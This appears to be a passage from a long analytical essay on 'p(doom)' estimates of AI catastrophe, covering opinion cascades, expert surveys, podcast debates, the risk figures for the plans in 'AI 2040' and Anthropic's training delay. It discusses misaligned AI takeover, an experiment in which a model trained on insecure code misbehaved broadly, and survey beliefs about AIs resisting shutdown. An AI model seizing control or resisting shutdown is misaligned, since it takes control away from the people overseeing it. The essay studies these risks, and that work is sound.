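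One critic of p(doom) explains this with a jar of beans. The first person writes down a guess of 1,000. The world's greatest expert on counting beans was about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and settles on 3,000. This may well improve the expert's answer, but the written guesses now average 2,000 instead of the 3,000 that the two private guesses would have averaged, because the first person's opinion has received three quarters of the weight.

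The effect fades slowly as more people answer. Suppose ten people give their p(doom)s in turn, and everyone after the first reports the midpoint between their inside view and the average of the answers so far. The weight of the first person's inside view in the final average is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/8) × … × (1 − 1/20) ≈ 35%,

while the tenth person's gets 5%. If the first person's inside view is 10% and everyone else's is 50%, the published average will be about 36%, although the average inside view is 46%.

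Averaging only inside views would avoid this, but inside views can be extreme. Whenever the critic tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence turns out well without some mysterious breakthrough, the attempt fails. The critic therefore gives an inside-view p(doom) of 100% and asks people to use that figure in averages, but believes the probability is much lower after allowing for ignorance. A reader objected that such allowances can come from historical comparisons as well as other people's opinions. Examples include what happened when humans met Neanderthals and how well the first governments with standing armies prevented coups. An average of pure inside views would leave that evidence out.

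Yudkowsky would rather people exchanged evidence than overall estimates. A pessimistic man might start, for no good reason, with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then learn of a promising alignment technique and lower the odds to 9 to 1. If a woman who thinks the odds are even asks for his p(doom), he will say 90%, and she may become more worried. Yet all he has learned is good news, which lowered his odds by a factor of 11. If he told her about the technique instead, and she found it equally convincing, her estimate should fall from 50% to about 8%.

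*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that the term has led to cascades of copied opinion and to "keynesian beauty contests". The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who described a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, rather than the ones they find prettiest. (The tournament's reciprocal scoring deliberately rewarded forecasters for a similar skill.) The essay adds that this would have happened even without explicit probabilities. That is probably true, since people can copy one another's alarm or calm without numbers, but a number is easier to copy exactly.

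### Watching the total

Another critic thinks p(doom) gets too much of the field's attention. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in unrelated ways. People then argued about whether this was good or bad for alignment, and so whether p(doom) had gone down or up. Gossip can carry very little information, so listeners remember "up" or "down" even if the speaker gave good reasons, and nobody can use that to design a better experiment or law. The critic wants people to pass on specific findings, such as that this misbehaviour differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. The critic would limit p(doom) to less than perhaps 5% of people's conversations.

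A reader observed that thinking about the chance of losing is usually harmful in a physical fight but can be useful in chess, because someone in a losing position should take more risks and complicate the game. The critic replied that a good deal in go depends on whether particular groups of stones are safe, and that when playing, the critic thinks about those groups and rarely about the chance of winning directly. Another reader would act very differently if their p(doom) were below 20%, because the main obstacles would be different. The chess example and the 20% threshold are good reasons to have a rough estimate, but much weaker reasons to revise it after every piece of news, since a chess player whose chances drop from 30% to 28% will hardly play differently.

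Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models, recently refused to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking people for quick guesses makes the numbers seem more important than they are.

Nanda doesn't object to all probabilities of doom. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave a probability for each of the six premises and 9% for the whole argument, but he had a defined outcome, a deadline and room to explain himself. His lack of confidence is the weaker of his two reasons for objecting, because he could have given a range, as the writer who reposted Yudkowsky's thread recommends. His other reason, what the question implies, would apply to a range too.

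### What the surveys can show

Most of the evidence so far is anecdotal. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers, and most of those had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so they apparently come from seven people.

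Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field found two clusters of belief. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Field does not report respondents' p(doom), but Growiec and Prettner describe the clusters as a camp with a low p(doom) and a camp with a high one, which is a reasonable guess.

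The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may reflect unfamiliarity more than disagreement.

His results support this only weakly. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. (Field's summary says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well and 37% knew at least a little about it.)

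Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and there was no significant difference between the readings. Field sees this as a sign of firmly held worldviews and perhaps some defensiveness. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text.

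The survey doesn't show whether respondents' answers reflect group identity or honest disagreement. Anyone who sincerely expects AI to remain a tool should also expect to be able to turn it off, so these beliefs would be correlated even without group loyalty. Loyalty would be easier to detect in beliefs that don't follow from one another, and there the results count slightly against it. Respondents' views on whether AIs might deserve moral concern had little to do with their other answers. Industry staff rejected the claim that safety work wastes time even more firmly than safety researchers did (average agreement of 1.86 against 2.14). If people were answering out of loyalty, safety researchers should have rejected it more firmly. However, both averages come from very few people.

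Field found a strong connection between what people want and what they believe. Those who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement with the statement that we can always turn AIs off at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Believing that AI is easy to control is a good reason to want AGI soon, but wanting it could also motivate the belief.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) instead examined people's arguments, using language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, compared them in more than 9,000 pairs, and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. About 40% of these root disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values. Yann LeCun and Roman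 Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

These look like honest disagreements about the world, though someone who had chosen a side for social reasons would also defend it with causal claims. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do. Podcast guests also have hours to explain themselves, unlike people swapping numbers at a party. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based mainly on forecasts and causes may harden into conflicts of identity.

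Ahmed and colleagues looked more directly at the social side in an ethnography of the AI safety community, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). They observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and described close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. People in such a community could easily copy one another's numbers. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 gives some evidence that they would, since each camp expected to change its estimates most if its own authorities changed theirs, though such deference may be sensible.

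A direct test would be to randomly assign people to state their p(doom) either anonymously or in front of colleagues. If people use the number to signal group identity, the public answers should be closer than the anonymous ones to what the colleagues believe. Kestin and Soares polled their Harvard audience anonymously, which they thought would reduce social pressure without eliminating it, but they collected no public answers for comparison.

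### The number as a conversation opener

A p(doom) estimate can be informative even when it signals group identity. *In partial defence of p(doom)* considers asking someone who develops AI at a leading company for theirs. If the answer is below 1%, the person probably doesn't know the arguments, and the conversation should start with those. If it is 80%, the two already agree on the large picture and can discuss what somebody in that job ought to do. The number is much less useful between people who both know the basics, and the essay suggests they discuss how the world might survive. Its author, whose own p(doom) is about 80%, doesn't think the term is particularly worth spreading.

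The essay also recommends citing Hinton's belief that the risk is above 50% as a reason to take the arguments seriously. But that figure is his inside view, and a listener who later learns that he usually says 10–20% may feel misled.

Asking for a number can also bring out worries that people don't volunteer. A commenter noticed that many AI safety researchers are cheerful and never mention that they think everyone will probably die. If asked how high the risk is, they say "high", which a climate scientist would also say about climate change. Asking for their p(doom) usually gets a more revealing answer, even from those who first say how much they dislike the question.

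Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about AI risk, regularly asks guests for their p(doom). In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he gives his own as 50%. He has conceded that if nearly everybody's estimate were between 10% and 90%, p(doom) would be a "dumb meme" and arguing over 30% or 70% would waste a debate. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the use of probability or give an answer he considers crazy, such as 0.1%. He says the question yields perhaps one bit of information, but an important one. One bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. His figure is about right, since a question that a third of people answer one way and two thirds the other yields 0.92 bits on average.

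Shapira's best example is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for banning superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, opposed a ban. Shapira thought the debate became much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least about 9,000, so no single argument was likely to make them agree. Listeners could also see why they wanted such different policies.

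Shapira thinks the two men's policies follow from their estimates. That is plausible for estimates so far apart, although a person who dislikes regulation also has a motive to find the risk small. The explanation is less convincing for estimates in the middle of the range. Growiec and Prettner point out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of roughly 10–25% in interviews while their companies keep building more powerful AI. Many people with the same estimates want those companies to stop.

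These defences also show how easily asking for someone's p(doom) becomes a test of that person. *In partial defence of p(doom)* says that someone who answers below 1% may be "dumb in some ways", and Shapira describes numbers as inside or outside "the galaxy of saneness". Both still favour talking to people who fail the test, which is better than ignoring them, but those people have little reason to expect an open-minded hearing.

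A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread suggested asking whether someone expects AI to kill everybody in the next few decades, which would keep most of the benefit. This question specifies an outcome and a rough date, and would separate Tegmark from Ball just as quickly. People could still answer with a number, but they could also say "probably not", or that it depends on whether something else happens first.

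## Ryan Greenblatt's estimates: risk conditional on what governments and companies do

Companies can choose to slow down and governments can choose to sign treaties, but a single p(doom) doesn't show how much difference either would make. The critic who explained double counting with a jar of beans calls this fault fatalism, and asks readers how likely they are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next 60 seconds. A stranger watching them could sensibly estimate the probability, but the readers themselves should just decide whether to say it.

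Stating a probability can also change it. If a man tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may take this to mean he doesn't believe in the marriage and answer with 14%, and he may then raise his own estimate. The critic thinks something similar happens when leaders of companies or countries say they don't expect their rivals to slow down, because the rivals conclude that the speaker doesn't intend to slow down either.

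Some people have a low p(doom) because they trust humanity to notice the danger and stop in time. Suppose one of them gives a 95% chance that humanity slows down, with a 2% risk of doom if it does and an 80% risk if it doesn't. The total is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9%.

Someone who gives this estimate thinks going ahead at full speed would probably end in disaster, though 5.9% sounds like mild concern. If governments found the figure reassuring and the chance of a slowdown fell to 50%, the total would rise to 41%.

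### Two people at 40%

Carol puts the risk at 10% if there is an international treaty on AI and 50% if there isn't, and gives the treaty a 25% chance. Her p(doom) is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%.

Dan thinks the risk is 40% with or without a treaty, so his p(doom) is also 40%. If diplomats raised the chance of a treaty from 25% to 50%, Carol's p(doom) would fall to 30% and Dan's would stay at 40%. Carol therefore has a strong reason to campaign for the treaty, while Dan would need some other reason, such as fear of an arms race.

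A reader of Isaac King's post complained that p(doom) looks like a constant of nature when people don't say what response they are assuming. Someone else suspected that many people ignore the response and give the probability of doom if nobody acts. If so, Carol might have answered 50%, and a listener couldn't tell which of her two numbers that was.

### Replies to the charge of fatalism

One reader answered that a belief about the future can take one's own choices into account. For example, someone alone at a computer, with no reason to speak, can truthfully give a probability near zero that they will say "Zimbabwe". The critic agreed, but added that the probability is low only because the person chooses not to say it, and that people who forget this may overlook their own power.

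Most people have very little power over AI, though. The same reader estimated that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their own best and worst future choices. Another person used to tell people that it makes no sense to state a probability that depends on one's own actions. When asked whether they really thought they could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of per cent, they admitted that this was a pretty good answer.

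This is a good answer to the claim that such a probability is meaningless, but it is not a reason to do nothing. If doom means that everyone dies, a change of 0.01 percentage points in its probability amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Some people may also be able to change the probability by far more than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, is said to have told another researcher that replacing the head of one AI company could move his p(doom) by at least ten percentage points. Other readers argued that people who think alike tend to act alike, so each should choose as if choosing for the whole group, as many voters do. How far this reasoning extends is disputed, and one participant thought such links between people's decisions might be rare.

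A self-described pessimist replied differently, arguing that people can expect to lose and still try hard to win. A high school football captain whose team is about to play professionals should look for unusual tactics and play as well as possible, but would be foolish to expect victory. In this view, good leaders judge coldly whether a plan will work and keep searching for a better one.

That seems right, and it means that having a high p(doom) isn't defeatist in itself. But the number still isn't a useful guide to action. A captain who knows only that the team has a 5% chance of winning doesn't know which tactics would raise that chance to 10%.

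### Asking for a policy instead

Yudkowsky would replace p(doom) with a question about action: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" A policy is sufficient if it would work, and necessary if humanity can't survive without it. Someone who answers "compulsory safety tests" evidently thinks the danger is manageable, while someone who answers "a permanent worldwide ban" does not. The listener learns roughly how worried each person is and what they want done.

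The question suits people with firm views. One reader of Yudkowsky's thread, who thinks it is impossible in principle to align a superintelligence reliably, readily answered that there should be a permanent halt, because eventually either somebody builds one or nobody does. The same reader had once argued fruitlessly with someone about the value of free speech, but the two quickly agreed when the reader described some mechanisms that social media companies could adopt.

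Others found the question almost as hard to interpret as p(doom). One commenter asked whose policy Yudkowsky had in mind, since it could be a UN-enforced treaty, a rule from American regulators, or a plan that 20 people at each of the 20 leading laboratories somehow all adopt. The commenter also asked why there should be only one policy, when several individually inadequate measures might be enough together.

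That part is easy to fix, since two measures can count as one policy. The word "necessary" is a bigger problem. If any one of 13 measures would save humanity, none of them is necessary, and the only accurate answer is all 13 joined by "or". One reader suggested asking for a minimal *sufficient* policy instead. Another saw no virtue in doing the minimum to prevent extinction.

The question also doesn't specify how much risk may remain. A policy that lowers the probability of extinction to 10% may be much easier to adopt than one that lowers it to 1%. Commenters tried to guess what Yudkowsky meant by "prevent". One proposed a risk no higher than that of nuclear war. Another recalled him saying that he would accept any solution with at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find where he had said it.

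Someone defended the question by comparing it to asking what it would take to fix a door. People answer that the door needs a new hinge, and nobody objects that it only has a certain probability of working. The response was that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. People in 1920 could have discussed which policies would make peace more likely, and how, but nobody could have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for the next 50 years.

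A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread wanted to combine the action that his question asks about with a probability like p(doom), which doesn't specify an action. The commenter considered the most useful numbers to be the chances of a bad outcome given both how hard alignment turns out to be and what strategy people follow.

### The plans in *AI 2040*

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. When his colleague Buck Shlegeris asked for his p(doom) on the group's podcast, Greenblatt said the answer depended on the definition, then discussed the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI. He has since given separate estimates of this risk for different government and company policies.

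These estimates belong to a larger set by Greenblatt and his five co-authors on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario written for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. *First look* (Axios, 2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes. The scenario also sketches what might happen if the United States chose differently. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the estimates and the definitions they use. The risks in the table are co-author Eli Lifland's estimates for a world in which somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates, including Greenblatt's.

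| Plan | What governments and companies do | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and others agree to slow down, check each other's compliance and make AI research public | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by at least two months through regulation, without sabotage | 55% | 8–25% |
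| C | The leading company slows down by at least a month, without regulation | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Another option, Plan S, would halt frontier development for at least a few years. Lifland's comparison gives no risk estimate for it. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A if the agreement lasted, but they expect the agreement to collapse.

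Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in Plan A being substantially better than B, C or D. His estimates can still be used to compare campaigns. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower his overall risk of takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it from D to C would lower it by 0.15. He should therefore prefer to work for the treaty unless moving a point to Plan A is more than about three times as hard as moving one to Plan C.

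A treaty wouldn't guarantee a good outcome even if it prevented an AI takeover. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. The 30-point difference covers futures in which AI systems don't seize control but which still fall short of great, perhaps because a few people hold most of the power.

### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt is more optimistic than most of his co-authors about the worse plans. He puts the risk of takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Kokotajlo, one of those co-authors, puts it at roughly 70% and 90%.

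All five authors who estimated the plans' chances thought Plan D the likeliest, and Greenblatt gave it 28%. Plan D therefore contributes

28% × 45% = 12.6%

to his total. Hamamoto doesn't report how Greenblatt divided the other 72%, so 12.6% is only a minimum. If the risk across all those other futures averaged 20%, his total would be 27%. If it averaged 40%, the total would be 41%.

The separate estimates are more useful than either total. Greenblatt's imply that one company could cut the risk by more than half, compared with a race, by giving up part of its lead. Someone who agreed with him would have good reason to join that company and argue for a slowdown. But someone who agreed with Kokotajlo would expect the same slowdown to leave a 70% chance of takeover, and might think only a treaty was worth the effort.

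Individual authors' estimates of the risk of takeover under Plan A range from 19% to 30%. If Greenblatt's estimate is in that range, a treaty between the US and China would be at most about one percentage point safer than a voluntary slowdown by one company. He can't mean this quite literally, since he supports Plan A. The estimates for the two plans may not describe the same conditions, because those for Plan C come from a chapter of the scenario, which tells a particular story, while the range for Plan A comes from Lifland's comparison of many possible versions of each plan. Greenblatt may also want a treaty for other reasons, such as a lower risk of war.

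*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Greenblatt as saying when the scenario came out that Plan A probably won't happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. This would make little sense as a remark about his total p(doom). An unlikely plan has little influence on a person's total because it gets little weight, but it may still be the best thing to work for.

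### Where one plan ends and the next begins

Conditional estimates need conditions that people can recognise, but the boundaries between these plans are unclear. If the leading company slows down for three weeks, the world is on Plan D and Lifland's estimate of the risk is 75%, while a five-week slowdown puts the world on Plan C, where the estimate is 60%. Two extra weeks can't plausibly reduce the risk by 15 percentage points. The estimates are averages over very different versions of each plan, and a slowdown that barely qualifies as Plan C is probably much more dangerous than the average one.

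The estimates for a given plan don't always seem to assume the same condition. Lifland gives Plan C a 60% risk in his comparison, but the scenario lists him as close to 50%. The comparison splits off regulated slowdowns as C+, which may explain the difference. In an interview about the scenario, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, below the 19–30% for takeover. These numbers are compatible because a takeover need not be a total catastrophe, but a reader could easily mistake them for estimates of the same outcome. The comparison gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, while a summary of the interview gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it".

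One plan can also turn into another. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the US might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. That approach would begin as Plan C+ and end as Plan A. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a complete shutdown. Asking him for the risk "under Plan A" is therefore ambiguous unless the question specifies whether to include that switch.

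The list is also incomplete. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* complained that it leaves out a US government takeover of the AI companies. The story for Plan B does merge the major companies' work into a single project under the president, but as part of a campaign against China. A government could take over the companies without sabotaging anyone, and it isn't clear which risk estimate would then apply.

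### Why a treaty might be bad news

A conditional estimate can mislead even if its condition is perfectly defined, because the condition may be evidence of something else. A treaty, like the strict AI law that participants in the adversarial collaboration considered, could be a sign that something had frightened governments, or that they were unusually competent and so more likely to handle other things well.

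Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and expects governments to be readier to sign a treaty if it is hard:

| | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Alignment is easy | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The treaty halves the risk in either case. But if this person hears that governments have signed one, the chance that alignment is hard goes up from 50% to 80%, since four treaties in five happen in the hard case. The risk given a treaty is therefore

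0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

If governments fail to sign, the chance that alignment is hard drops to 40%, and the risk is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%.

The 5-point difference between these two conditional probabilities understates how much the treaty lowers the risk. To measure its effect, one has to keep the chance that alignment is hard at 50% in both cases. The risk is then 17.5% if governments sign and 35% if they don't, a difference of 17.5 points.

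The same problem affects the plans in *AI 2040*. A company that voluntarily gives up its lead is probably more careful than most, so part of the gap between C and D may reflect the kind of company that would choose C. A campaigner who forces a reckless company to wait for a month shouldn't expect risk to fall by the full 15 or 25 points.

### A conditional number in public

Estimates also lose their conditions when people repeat them, as when Christiano's 50-50 estimate for the most reckless path became a forecast for the next year or so. Hamamoto made a similar mistake in the first version of an article on *AI 2040*, giving 42% as the authors' estimate of Plan A's chance of success, and later corrected it. The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future *if* somebody attempts the plan. Multiplying it by the 3–15% chance that somebody does gives roughly 1–6% for a great future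 through Plan A.

Mowshowitz expected that most people would never read the scenario and would reduce it to a few sentences, beginning with the advice to slow down AI and make a deal with China. His list of the five points most likely to remain in such a summary contains no estimate of risk. That may be fine for a campaign, but people comparing plans need both the risk estimates and the conditions they depend on.

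A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread predicted the same confusion over another suggested replacement for p(doom), the risk if somebody builds superintelligence soon with today's techniques. Developers won't use exactly those techniques, so the estimate could greatly exaggerate the actual risk. The commenter expected endless frustrating conversations in which one person quotes this number and another takes it as a forecast.

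Journalists can misreport an unconditional p(doom) too. When Hubinger gave an estimate of 10%, a newspaper added a condition that he hadn't stated. But more gets left out when a speaker gives several estimates, because journalists usually have room for only one.

### What Anthropic's delay achieves

The plans describe the behaviour of whole countries and industries, but forecasters can also estimate the effect of a single decision. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei made recommendations for AI legislation and announced that his company, Anthropic, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,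 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought his group's model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff and their AI systems can spend the six weeks finding better methods that will improve the eventual model.

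Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. If Anthropic did this throughout the period in which AI takes over the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delay grows because the wait applies to each improved model. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommended as a legal requirement, would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

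*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day one by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't delay superintelligence by that long. Both sets of results come from the same group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

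All these estimates measure time, which is hard to convert into risk. Lifland's comparison of the plans implies two very different conversion rates. He expects the period between AI that automates programming and AI that could take over to last about six years under Plan A and one year under Plan D. Plan A's five extra years come with 47 points less risk, or roughly 0.8 points a month, so two or three days would correspond to less than a tenth of a point. Under Plan C he expects the period to last 1.1 years, a tenth of a year longer than under Plan D, with 15 points less risk. At that rate, two or three days would correspond to about one point.

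The rates differ by a factor of about 16, so the risk must also depend on what people do with the time. Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security around it, and a reader of his essay pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Those changes could reduce the risk even if they didn't delay dangerous AI.

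Amodei seems to think that the right choices within the US could make the risk "very small". Lifland thinks making it that small would take many years of slowing down, which would probably require an agreement with China because the US lead is much shorter than that. He puts the risk of takeover at 55% if the slowdown comes through domestic regulation alone.
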